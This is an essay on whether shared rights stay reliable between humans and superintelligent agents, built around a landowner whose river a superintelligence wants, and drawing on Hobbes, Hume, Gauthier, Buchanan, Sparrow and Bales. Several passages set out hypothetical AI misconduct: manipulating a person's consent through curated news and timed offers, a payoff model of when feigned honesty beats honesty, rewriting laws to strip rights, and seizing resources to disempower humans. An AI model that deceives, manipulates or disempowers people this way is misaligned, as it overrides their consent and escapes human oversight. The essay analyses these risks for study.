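# Whether shared rights stay reliable between humans and far more capable superintelligent or uploaded agents

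## What it means for a right to be reliable between very unequal parties

People who expect artificial agents far more capable than humans often hope that both sides will live under shared rights, a single set of rights to life, property and contract that binds and protects both. A right here is a claim that others must respect by acting, or refraining from acting, in certain ways. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a detailed case for extending such rights to AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that today's law leaves humans and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move is to disable or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though the fight would badly harm both. They think that giving AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations already have would lower that risk. It is uncertain whether humans could keep relying on their own rights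 when dealing with an agent able to overpower them, foresee their choices and shape what they agree to.

Suppose a woman owns four hundred hectares of upland with a river, and makes 20,000 dollars a year grazing sheep there. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial agent far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, wants the land because the river would cool its computers. This definition is stricter than the one in Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), which requires only that the agents generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. It is also stricter than Salib and Goldstein's definition of "AGI", which need only be at least as smart as humans. The superintelligence has no use for the landowner's work. If she leases the land, she will live like the people in a future that Guive Assadi, who has written in favour of property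 rights for AIs, described to Filan in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Those people own land and companies, and AIs do basically all the work.

Suppose the upland is worth 100,000 dollars a year to the superintelligence, and it offers her a rent of 60,000. The lease would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes someone better off and no one worse off, judged by each party's own preferences. But the size of the gain depends on the baseline, which here is her title to the land. If the baseline were instead the no-agreement outcome, in which the superintelligence fights for the land, a rent of one dollar might count as an improvement for her.

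### Three senses in which she owns the land

She may own the land morally, because she came by it fairly and others ought to leave it to her. She may own it legally, because a registry lists her title and the law requires courts to uphold it. She may also own it in fact, because nobody brings machines onto it without asking and buyers go away when she refuses their offers.

Leif Wenar's *Rights*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes moral rights, which are grounded in moral reasons, from legal rights, which are grounded in a society's laws. Economists also use "right" in a factual sense. In *Economic Property Rights*, Barzel and Allen (2023) define an economic property right as a person's ability, in expected terms, to exercise a choice over a thing. The strength of the right is a probability, which thieves can lower, as can deer and rabbits in a vegetable garden. Someone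 walking through Central Park at eleven at night has a legal and moral right to do so but may still be robbed, and the robber then has the use of a wallet that is neither legally nor morally his. Legal rights usually strengthen economic rights because police and courts enforce them, but Barzel and Allen hold that legal rights are neither necessary nor sufficient for economic ones.

Reliability concerns rights in the factual sense, with a condition added. A right is reliable when one can expect the stronger party to respect it even when breaking it would benefit that party in the single case. The landowner's hold on her upland may have been close to certain for years simply because nobody else wanted it. Those years gave her no evidence of reliability, which is first tested when the superintelligence notices the river. Her moral and legal rights still matter as possible causes of protection,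 since the moral right may move the superintelligence and somebody may enforce the legal one.

In *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist David Friedman asked what enforces a citizen's right to have the police arrest a thief, and what enforces that in turn. His answer is commitment. In an essay of the same title that reworks the argument, he imagines a neighbour who threatens to dump his trash over your fence every week unless you pay him five dollars. Clearing it up would take ten or twenty dollars' worth of effort. Friedman predicts that you will still refuse to pay, and will spend more than that on fighting him. People defend certain boundaries with effort out of proportion to what is at stake, and their neighbours know this, so they mostly keep off. Friedman compares this with the way birds and fish hold a territory, where the trespasser usually retreats unless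 he is much stronger than the defender.

An arrangement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because doing so benefits them, with no outside enforcer. Between neighbours of similar strength, Friedman's lines can come close to that. James Buchanan, in *Beyond Pragmatism*, was less confident that rules could be self-enforcing. He argued that every member of a group does best by breaking the rules alone while the others keep them, so the group needs some means of enforcement. Both routes are difficult for the landowner. Her own resistance does the superintelligence little harm, and an outside enforcer would have to be strong enough to restrain it, which may mean another superintelligence.

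### Power and knowledge

Power asymmetry is a gap in the ability to take, destroy, defend or punish. Knowledge asymmetry is a gap in the ability to foresee outcomes and to predict and influence another's choices. They tend to grow together, since an agent that foresees more can build better weapons, but either can exist alone. A fleet of armed bulldozers could take a landowner's upland even if its software were too simple to predict her choices. A superintelligence confined to one guarded computer, without money or machines, could take nothing by force but might still know what to say to persuade her to sign the land over.

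A much weaker party is less able to deter violations of its rights, and a party that knows much less is less able to give meaningful consent. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, while humans would lack the skill to tell which proposals would cheat them. Allies who would fight for the landowner would not help her recognize a dishonest offer. An honest adviser as clever as the buyer might, but could not stop someone from bulldozing the land by force.

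Superior knowledge can also protect the landowner, because an agent that sees further ahead can better foresee how a theft would harm it later. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI may also make it cheaper to detect fraud, monitor compliance and commit credibly to contracts. Those savings help the landowner only if she, or someone she has good reason to trust, controls the tools used for checking.

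### The worry in four steps

Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, compresses Yudkowsky's view into a few lines: only hard power and ethics make a boundary bind, and the AIs will have all of the power and none of the ethics. Written out as an argument about rights, the worry runs:

1. A right governs the stronger party's conduct only while respecting it pays that party, or while the party cares about respecting it for its own sake.
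2. A large enough gap in power and knowledge removes the payment.
3. Nothing guarantees that the party cares.
4. So, once the gap is large enough, the right ceases to govern the party's conduct.

The first three steps support a weaker conclusion than the fourth. Even if nothing guarantees the motive, it may still be present, so these steps show only that the landowner has no assurance of keeping her land. That already counts against the reliability of her right. Predicting that she will lose the land requires a stronger third step, that such an agent probably will not care.

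Step 1 is hard to fault if "pays" and "cares" are read broadly. "Pays" has to include rent, fear of retaliation and the goodwill of onlookers who shun thieves, and "cares" has to include sympathy, principle and any habit of rule-keeping that developers manage to train into the agent.

The main objections to step 2 draw on economics. Goldstein and Salib apply the principle of comparative advantage to civilisations of very different technological capability. The principle is that two parties can both gain when each specialises in what it does relatively well, even if one of them is better at everything. Assadi argues that AIs that depend on property themselves would hesitate to rob the landowner even if she were of no use to them, because the next victim might be one of them or someone they trade with. Robin Hanson has made a related comparison with retirees, whom the young could rob but do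 not. A reply on Yudkowsky and Soares's companion site is that AIs could honour each other's property and ignore ours, much as nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief.

Patience can make stealing more attractive. An agent's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values next year's payoff relative to this year's, and a patient agent's is close to 1. Suppose that seizing the upland would save the superintelligence 60,000 dollars a year in rent forever, at a one-off cost of a million dollars in fighting and clearing up. The saved rent is worth the yearly sum divided by one minus the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9 that is 600,000 dollars, so the superintelligence signs the lease, but at 0.99 it is six million, so it takes the land. Goldstein and Salib expect beings that live for millennia to care more about the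 long run, and they count this in favour of liberal institutions, but a patient agent also puts a higher value on land it could steal. Its patience helps the landowner if the penalty for theft lasts as long as the gain. For example, stealing would no longer pay if other agents permanently refused to deal with a thief and this cost the thief 70,000 dollars a year, more than the rent it saved.

The dispute over step 3 is about what would move the strong to respect the weak. David Hume imagined creatures too weak to make anyone feel their resentment, and the question of what would move others to respect them remains open. Carlsmith thinks many humans already have the motive, which he calls niceness: giving the preferences of others some intrinsic weight. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being inside a computer that belongs to extremely slow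 aliens. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman, being nice, would not slaughter them all while escaping. But Yudkowsky regards niceness as an accident of humans, or at most of evolved creatures, and does not expect AIs to have it by default. An upload, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain, would presumably start with that person's kindness and vices. The motives of other superintelligent agents depend on how people build and train them.

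### Three ways a right can fail

A property right has several parts, and the landowner could lose her right through any of them. Wenar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows the jurist Wesley Hohfeld in distinguishing a claim, a power and an immunity. The claim puts others under a duty to stay off the land. The power lets the owner waive that duty or transfer the property. The immunity means others cannot alter her claim.

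In an open breach, the superintelligence violates the owner's claim. It sends machines onto the upland, fences off the river and ignores her letters. This is expropriation, taking what someone owns without their consent or adequate payment, and anybody can see it. She still has her title and her moral right, but she has lost the land.

A superintelligence can engineer an owner's consent to a sale without trespassing on her property. Over a year, it chooses which news of the drought reaches her, learns that she is lonely, has a friendly voice mention the coast now and then, and makes its offer on the evening when it predicts she will say yes. She exercises her power to sell, the registry records the sale, and a court finds nothing wrong with it. Manipulation means influencing a choice by bypassing or exploiting the chooser's reasoning, which the superintelligence does here and a buyer who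 simply offers a good price does not. The sale may even pass as a Pareto improvement, because she really does prefer a flat by the sea by the time she signs. The Pareto test takes her preferences as given, so it cannot detect that the superintelligence shaped them.

The stronger party can also change who holds rights, and then the weaker party loses her immunity. A new statute might provide that a title lapses unless its holder answers legal filings within a second, or that only agents above some level of competence may own land. Such a statute could take her land legally and without her consent. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a city whose founding laws give most of the property and all of the big decisions to mice, and order the human residents to obey. It argues that one can predict the city will later have different laws without knowing the day of the revolution. Changing who holds rights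 need not be unjust. Assadi points out that people once owned slaves as well as the kinds of things they own now, and that nobody owns slaves any more. But if the superintelligence can reassign her title whenever it likes, she cannot rely on that title, whether or not the reassignment is just.

Anyone who judged the system by its recorded thefts would count only the case at the river. They would miss the sale on the coast, because the seller was content, and the woman's case, because after the statute she had no title that could be stolen.

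### What each kind of evidence can test

Philosophical argument can test whether the conclusion follows from the four steps and whether "caring" could bind an agent that has nothing to fear, but it cannot measure the gap. Formal models bear mostly on step 2. A modeller assumes values for the payoffs, the losses from a fight and the discount factor, then calculates whether theft yields more than trade, as in the rent example. The result shows where the threshold lies for those values, but not what the real values will be.

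Strong peoples have historically both kept and broken their word to weak ones when land was at stake. The strong were human in every case, so the power gap was smaller than the difference in weapons suggests. Friedman remarks that even an absolute ruler must sleep, and that someone can kill him while he does. A superintelligence may never be vulnerable in that way, and may not need soldiers who could change their minds.

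Experimenters, unlike historians, can deliberately vary the gap between the parties. They can give a person or a current AI system the chance to take from a weaker party, remove the penalty and observe the result, or they can measure how far an AI shifts somebody's choices. But the stakes are usually small, and even the most capable subject available is far less capable than a superintelligence. Incidents in which AI systems overstep their limits without being set up to do so can show that a disposition exists outside experiments. They are much weaker evidence of how common it is, because a case is recorded only when somebody notices it, and engineered consent is the failure people are least likely to notice.

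## Philosophical arguments about justice between unequals

Thomas Hobbes and David Hume both tied justice to a rough equality of strength and described what they thought would follow without it. Hobbes began the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery* by denying that any gap among humans is large enough to matter. He argued that one man may be stronger or quicker than another, but the weakest can still kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because he took prudence to be only experience, which people gain equally when they spend equal time on the same things.

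Hobbes argued that this equality first produces war. Two people who want the same thing have equal hope of getting it, so they become enemies, and each is safest if he strikes first. Equality also makes peace worth having, because nobody can expect to win for good. People therefore agree to set up a common power that can overawe them all. Before they have one, Hobbes wrote, there is no property, and a thing belongs to a man only as long as he can keep it.

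Little of Hobbes's claim would hold between the owner of the upland and a superintelligence that wants her river. The superintelligence might foresee any plot she made. Equal time would not give them equal experience, since a program running as a thousand copies that pooled what they learned would gather nearly three years of experience in a day. Hobbes's point about alliances holds up best, because other people, or other AIs that feared the same treatment, might join her.

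Hobbes asks in *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature* by what right God rules. He argues that human sovereigns need a pact because nobody could win dominion over all the rest by force. In his view, if one man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes therefore derives God's right to rule from omnipotence, not from having created people. He cites Job, an innocent man whom God afflicted. If a superintelligence's power were irresistible, the same reasoning would give it dominion over humans without any agreement, and they could not call its treatment of them unjust.

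### Hume's creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however much we provoked them. He argued that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would not be bound by justice towards them. They could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

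He prepared the ground with other cases in which justice has no work to do. Nobody claims air as property, because there is plenty for all. The survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, without asking whose it was. A good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword. Written out, his reasoning about the creatures runs:

1. Rules of property and promise-keeping exist because the public gains from strict observance of them, and the duty to observe them has no other source.
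2. Where observing them would be useless, the duty lapses.
3. A stronger group gains from restraint only if the weaker group can make it suffer for a breach.
4. The creatures cannot make us suffer.
5. So we have no duty of justice towards them, and only kindness restrains us.

The argument is weakest where it moves from step 1, which requires rules to be useful to the public, to step 3, which requires them to be useful to the strong. A rule that let the creatures keep their homes would be very useful to them, so Hume can call it useless only by excluding them from the public. He does this by saying that society presupposes a degree of equality. Annette Baier's reading in *Hume on Resentment* shows how odd the creatures' position is. They are rational enough to obey, hand things over and resent having to, yet they neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.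 Someone who thinks that any rational being with something to lose belongs to the public can accept Hume's account of where justice comes from and still reject his conclusion.

Step 3 also leaves out what the strong might gain from the creatures' work. Later in the section, Hume argues that people should keep whatever they produce or improve, because knowing they will keep it encourages useful habits. Masters who wanted good work from the creatures would have the same reason to let them keep some of what they produce. This reason gives the landowner little protection, since the superintelligence has no use for her work.

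Hume's own examples suggest that step 5 is too hopeful. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over Native Americans tempted the Europeans to imagine that they stood to those peoples as humans stand to animals, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The stronger party judged the size of the gap for itself, and kindness, the only protection Hume had left to the weak, disappeared along with justice. His other example is more encouraging because it shows influence making up for a lack of force. He thought that men acting together have the force to deny women all property, but that women commonly break up the men's alliance through social skill and charm. Between the landowner and a superintelligence, though, the superintelligence would have most of the influence.

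### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier based a moral theory on mutual advantage. He defended the traditional idea that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists equate rationality with maximising one's own utility, which makes such a constraint look irrational. Gauthier answered that in many situations everyone ends up worse off if each person maximises directly, so we can think of morality as something rational people would agree to.

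The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for now, that the superintelligence needs the landowner's cooperation. Under their deal, she opens her gates to its machines, and it pays rent and leaves her pasture undisturbed. If both keep the deal, each gets a payoff of 2. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0, but both do worse if they both cheat than if they both keep the deal.

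Gauthier's solution is for agents to become constrained maximisers instead of straightforward maximisers, who cheat. Darwall (2022) describes a constrained maximiser as an agent that keeps mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and simply maximises in every other situation. It keeps these agreements only with partners who share its disposition, to avoid being exploited. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides the argument into two stages. First, acquiring the disposition is rational because it brings the highest utility an agent can get in practice from dealing with others who share it. Second, once an agent has the disposition, acting on it is also rational. The second stage is more doubtful, because an agent that had every reason to become trustworthy may have no further reason to be so once the landowner has opened the gates. A disposition the agent can drop at that moment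 is worthless to the landowner, so the theory works only if the disposition lasts.

If Gauthier's theory works, it can easily explain why people would do what they ought to do, which few rival theories can. It tries to show that moral rules serve our interests, and Margaret Moore notes that self-interest is an unproblematic motive.

The argument depends on certain conditions, and Koons (1994) lists two. Everyone must be worse off under universal injustice than under universal justice, and each participant must be at least "translucent", meaning that the others have a reasonably good chance of telling what kind of decision-maker she is. A large enough gap in power breaks the first condition, and a large enough gap in knowledge breaks the second.

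Suppose first that the superintelligence is powerful enough to seize the river with little loss to itself. Without an agreement it now gets 2.5 instead of 1, so keeping the deal would leave it half a point worse off. The situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and a constrained maximiser is free to take the river.

Eggers explains in *Applied ethics* that Gauthier and other modern contractarians rely on a purely hypothetical agreement, so their theories do not exclude a small child or a comatose patient merely for being unable to consent. They exclude people who have nothing to offer. Gauthier accepted this consequence and wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit. The landowner can consent, but she has something to offer only if the bargain begins by counting the upland as hers.

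Gauthier tried to secure that starting point with the Lockean proviso, which forbids people to better their own position by worsening somebody else's, so bargainers may not count what they have seized from others as their own. The landowner's title would then be part of the baseline, and the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, would lie well above a rent of one dollar. But the proviso is a condition that rational people place on those who want to cooperate with them, so an agent that can do without the landowner's cooperation has no reason to meet it.

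### When only one side can read the other

In the earlier case where the superintelligence needs her to open the gates, suppose that it can read her perfectly while she reads it badly. She is a constrained maximiser, so she opens the gates whenever she believes it is one too. Let *a* be the chance that she correctly trusts an honest superintelligence, and *b* the chance that a dishonest one fools her. If she does not trust it, it sees this, no deal happens, and its payoff is 1.

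The honest superintelligence expects 2*a* + (1 − *a*), or 1 + *a*. The dishonest one expects 3*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 2*b*. Honesty therefore yields more only if *a* is more than twice *b*. If she recognises nine in ten honest agents and two in ten dishonest ones fool her, honesty yields 1.9 and pretence yields 1.4. If eight in ten dishonest agents fool her, pretence yields 2.6 while honesty still yields 1.9. If she cannot tell them apart at all, *a* equals *b*, and pretence yields more whenever she trusts anyone.

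So constrained maximisation is not enough by itself when only the superintelligence can read the other party's dispositions. Its insight helps the human somewhat, since an honest superintelligence would know that she keeps her word and would not turn her away out of suspicion. But its incentive to be honest comes from her ability to detect dishonesty, and she lacks that ability.

If the landowner does the same calculation, she will keep the gates shut, and the superintelligence will get 1 when it might have had 2. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. The superintelligence would gain by solving this problem, for instance by letting an inspector whom the landowner has good reason to trust examine how it makes decisions. It has that incentive only while it needs her consent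 and cannot get that consent more easily by seeming honest.

### Rights that do not depend on strength

Many philosophers think mutual advantage is the wrong basis for justice. Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people ordinarily think justice matters most where power is very unequal, whereas on Hume's account it does not apply there. Barry preferred to base justice on impartiality, meaning rules that nobody could reasonably reject whatever their position. On that view, a landowner has as strong a claim against a superintelligence as against a neighbour. To explain why anyone would comply, Barry appealed to a desire to act in ways that one can justify to other people. Most humans have that desire to some degree, and a superintelligence might have it too, but the argument for impartiality would not by itself give it that desire.

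In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum examined the people and animals that contract theories leave out. She argued that these theories treat two questions as one: who designs a society's basic principles, and whom the principles are for. Because the contractors are roughly equal in power and want to gain from one another, they choose principles for beings like themselves, and people with severe disabilities must depend on charity. Separating the questions allows a group that could never help draft the principles to have full claims under them. On this view, humans could have full claims even if superintelligent agents came to write their laws. Nussbaum relied on human sociability and compassion, rather than self-interest, to hold together a society based on such principles, and she thought education could extend them.

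Natural-rights theories also begin with claims that people hold before any agreement. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the law of nature forbids everyone to harm another in life, health, liberty or possessions. The landowner's right would then not depend on a bargain. But Locke based human equality on our sharing the same faculties and belonging to the same rank of creature, and he contrasted us with inferior creatures, which he thought were made for our use. An agent with far greater faculties could use the same contrast to class humans as the inferior creatures. Locke also said that a law of nature would be in vain if nobody had the power to enforce it, and he gave everyone in the state of nature the right to punish offenders. The landowner would have that right against the superintelligence but would be unable to use it.

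Kant avoided Locke's difficulty over rank. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he applied the moral law to all rational beings, human or not, and forbade them to treat one another merely as means. Greater intelligence does not exempt anyone from this rule. Kant's principle also condemns the engineered sale, because the buyer bypassed the landowner's reason to obtain a signature.

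Kant's account of what would make people obey laws, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), is closer to Hobbes's. He wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent, because they could arrange their constitution so that their selfish aims held one another in check. This requires devils of comparable strength, since one who was much stronger than all the others could ignore the constitution.

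John Rawls gave the usual modern explanation of how people of unequal ability can have equal status. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he based equality on a range property, which everything within certain limits has to the same degree even though the underlying feature varies. For example, some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls thought that everyone with the capacity to form a plan of life and the capacity for a sense of justice is owed equal justice. On this view, a superintelligence might have far more of both capacities than a human, and they would still be equals.

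The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that Rawls never said where the line for equal status falls or why differences above it should stop mattering. The objection is more serious when the agents who draw the line are far more capable than we are. They might draw a second, higher line that admits only minds able to foresee the effects of a contract fifty years ahead, and describe everyone above it as equals. A defender of Rawls can answer that the first line marks a difference in kind, between beings that can understand and owe duties and beings that cannot, while the second marks only how well they do it. That is a good reason to treat everyone above the first line as equals, but it would not motivate an agent that is indifferent to such reasons.

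Following Hume, Rawls assumed that the members of his society are similar enough in power that none can dominate the rest, so he did not test the idea against a large gap in power. He thought citizens keep just rules because people who grow up under fair institutions, and benefit from others' goodwill, tend to respond in kind. This is a claim about human psychology, and an artificial agent need not develop in the same way.

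### Whether insight brings the motive

All the accounts that give the landowner a secure claim thus depend on the strong being motivated to respect it. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is the best-known reason not to assume they will be. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so an agent could excel at all three and still care only about how many paperclips exist.

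Others hope that moral truths can be discovered, as mathematical ones can, and that better minds would discover more of them and come to agree. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon developed a version of this idea in 2021, arguing that people who fear AI use "intelligence" in two senses. These people mean general intelligence when they explain how an AI could outgrow us, but only skill at achieving given goals when they explain why its goals would stay fixed. Müller and Cannon argued that a generally intelligent system could also consider whether its goals were worth having. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, lists this as one way AI goals might come to include respect for humans. Another is that rewards during training might lead systems to develop restrictions on the means they use, much like a person's refusal to steal even for a good cause.

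The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that indifferent agents are likely or that builders will produce them. But the hope that agents will converge on moral truth depends on two further assumptions that are hard to establish. The first is that finding a moral truth would motivate the agent that finds it, and philosophers have disagreed since before Hume about whether reason alone can do that. The second is that the agent would care whether moral arguments are sound. It could instead predict every moral argument a human would make, and even use the predictions to win that person's trust, without caring whether any of them are sound.

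The second step is that what the superintelligence finds by reflecting has to include her right. Even if reflection made it perfectly benevolent, it might take the upland with a clear conscience, because computers cooled by her river would help to cure a disease, while her sheep do nobody much good. Hume argued more generally that if everyone had the utmost tenderness for everyone else, nobody would have thought of deeds, promises or landmarks between fields. Carlsmith's niceness, which gives her preferences some weight, has a similar limit. It would prevent a theft that brought little benefit but permit one that brought a great deal. A right is reliable only if the agent values the boundary for its own sake, enough to respect it even when crossing it would do more good. Some humans value some boundaries this way, and an upload of one of them might too, but this attitude does not follow from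 intelligence.

### Whether powerful AI means powerless humans

An agent with no reason to respect a right may also have no reason to violate it. Bales examines what would have to be true for powerful AI systems with no concern for human flourishing to leave humans disempowered. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to get somebody to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over always requires someone who is subject to it, but one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains a good deal of power-to, and so do the patients. The usual arguments that AI systems will seek power concern power-to, because money and technology help with almost any goal. Concluding directly from these arguments that humans must lose out confuses power-to with power-over.

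He then asks about three kinds of loss. He uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over people, and concentrates on cases where AIs actually exercise it. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good day-to-day lives. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

AIs might seek power over humans to direct their labour or to avoid being shut down. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone", in which AIs are strong enough to control people but still want their labour or see them as a threat. AIs far more capable than this would have little motive to control anyone, though they would also have one less reason to avoid doing harm. Even within the zone, force would have to serve an AI better than trade, and war brings losses and risks for the side that starts it.

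The route through resources needs no such zone. An AI that gathers land, energy and raw materials can leave people without what they need, even if it never gives them an order. The landowner faces this danger, since the superintelligence wants her river and doesn't care whether she obeys. How much an AI gathers depends on the scope of its goal. Bales contrasts a system that has one minute to advise on one share trade with a system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first needs very few resources, while the second could always use more.

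In one of his scenarios, AIs leave humans most of the Earth's resources and build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way, either because they care slightly about us or because we have weapons that make the Earth not worth taking. Human property rights could then stay secure for centuries, while humans had no say in nearly everything that happened.

Bales ends with ten claims on which radical disempowerment largely depends. Four are about AI goals, three are about AIs' ability to gain power, and three are about their circumstances, including the Goldilocks zone and the advantage of force over trade. Disempowerment could happen even if some of the claims are false. Bales thinks the case for expecting it is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky's strong assumptions hold, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled. He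 guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. His verdict is fair for the general question, but the landowner is in a worse position than the average human because she owns something a powerful agent wants.

### Rights held at the strong party's pleasure

Suppose a superintelligence leaves a woman's upland alone, year after year, because it values her title to the land for its own sake. Her right is then reliable, but philosophers in the republican tradition would deny that she is free. Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading contemporary exponent, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. A party with this unchecked power dominates others even if it never uses it.

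Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied this to superintelligence. He began with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we were lucky, the computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow argued that making the computers kind, the usual aim of people who worry about this prospect, would still leave us as pets, free only for as long as our owners liked. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Sparrow thought that humans living beside even a friendly superintelligence would learn to please it, much as dogs and cats please us.

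A state also has far more power than any citizen. Pettit argues that this need not be domination, because citizens can contest what the government does. Sparrow stresses that the government must be bound by citizens' reasons as well as willing to listen to them, and that citizens' last check on it is their capacity to overthrow it. Humans would have no such check on a superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit it.

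Sparrow considers an AI that is certain never to want to harm us. He admits that the case strains our ideas about liberty and possibility, but argues that we would still be unfree, because the AI could act against us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it could not, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a being so limited would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also lock in any mistake it had made about our interests. He concludes that people who take the risk of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

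One reply is that this standard makes everyone unfree already. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of people could always overpower any individual if they chose to act together. This objection has some force against Pettit's general theory, but it is weaker when applied to a superintelligence. The landowner's neighbours could overpower her, but they would first have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out. Each of those steps gives her some protection that she would not have against a single superintelligent agent, which would only have to change its mind.

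A better reply accepts the standard and tries to meet it. In a note on Sparrow's argument, Bales mentions that a group of AI systems could build institutions that limit their members' capacity to exert power over humans. The landowner can be free from domination without being as strong as the agents around her, just as a citizen need not be as strong as the police. She needs something strong enough to stop them that she can activate when she judges that they have wronged her, and other superintelligent agents could provide that strength.

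This reply depends on who controls the institution. If the AIs that run it could dissolve it or close it to humans whenever they agreed to, a human would depend on the goodwill of a group instead of one agent. The reply succeeds to the extent that those AIs need the same institution to protect themselves from each other and cannot easily exclude humans from it.

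## Pareto accounts of rights and what happens to them as power shifts

Institutions last most easily when everyone under them is better off with them than without them, and on the Pareto account this is why rights persist. People leave each other's land alone and keep their promises because everyone, strong or weak, would be worse off if nobody did. The account relies on neither kindness nor a sense of justice, so it appeals to people who doubt that a superintelligence would have either. But how well each party would do without rights depends on its power, so a shift in power changes how much each party gains from keeping them.

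### Rights as a truce

In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) tries to explain how rights could emerge among self-interested people who are not equals. In the fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, he imagines two people on an island without law. Each divides their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing from the other. Eventually they settle into a pattern that neither can improve on alone. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution, a term he took from his colleague Winston Bush. Neither person agreed to this distribution, and it may be very unequal.

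Two people who guard their goods and steal from each other waste effort, so each gains if they agree to do less of both. Buchanan calls this agreement a disarmament contract and thinks law begins with it. The agreement is a truce whose terms reflect what each could have taken by force, and neither person has to admit that the other deserves what he has.

Buchanan gives a numerical example of this in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. Without law, A ends up with ten units of goods and B with two. The truce saves enough effort to give A fifteen and B seven. Years later, with the truce still unbroken, their relative strength changes. A comes to believe that a return to lawlessness would now leave them with six each, so B would lose only one unit while A would lose nine. Buchanan thinks A may then willingly accept thirteen units and let B have nine, because a smaller holding that B has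 reason to respect is worth more than a larger one that B may soon attack.

In that example the weaker party catches up, but the same reasoning is much less comforting when the stronger party pulls further ahead. Suppose the island still yields 22 units, but A can now seize everything and lose one unit in the fight, leaving A with 21 and B with nothing. The old division of fifteen and seven leaves A six units worse off than lawlessness would. The only divisions that both still prefer to a fight give B one unit or less.

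Buchanan saw that large gaps in power could lead to contracts resembling slavery. People able to eliminate others might prefer to let them work and then seize what they produce. Under the resulting truce, the weak could end up producing goods for the strong and keeping a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan conceded that this was a somewhat tortuous way to describe slavery, but he included it to keep his theory fully general. A guarantee of mutual gain can therefore be worth very little to the weaker party. The owner of the upland could not get even the slave's terms, because the superintelligence has no use for her work.

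The landowner's position is also weaker because the river would cool the superintelligence's computers just as well without her. Buchanan distinguishes wealth in skills from wealth in things. A thief can get as much from a field as its owner does, but gets nothing from a violinist's skill unless she plays. Buchanan therefore expected owners of land and other physical property to be more willing than skilled workers to offer concessions when strength shifts.

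An enforcer can maintain rights after power has shifted. Buchanan accepted that a sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights, however much they have come to differ from what people could get by fighting. But he expected enforcers to become reluctant as the difference grew, and he saw no obvious way to restrain the enforcer itself. He also argued that a claim is not a real right if an outside power can cancel it at will. If such a power can take five of a person's ten units whenever it likes, the person's claim to them is only nominal. By that standard, the landowner's title becomes nominal once no willing enforcer can restrain the superintelligence, even if it never takes any of her land.

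### Growth through voluntary cooperation

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann are more hopeful. In *Gaming the Future*, which they first published online and Duettmann (2024) later revised, they describe civilisation as a game that each generation inherits and passes on. They call a situation Pareto-preferred if moving to it would be a Pareto improvement. People tend to consent only to changes they expect to benefit from, so a civilisation that relies on consent should drift towards situations that are better for everyone. *Gaming the Future* calls this drift paretotropism, by analogy with plants growing towards light.

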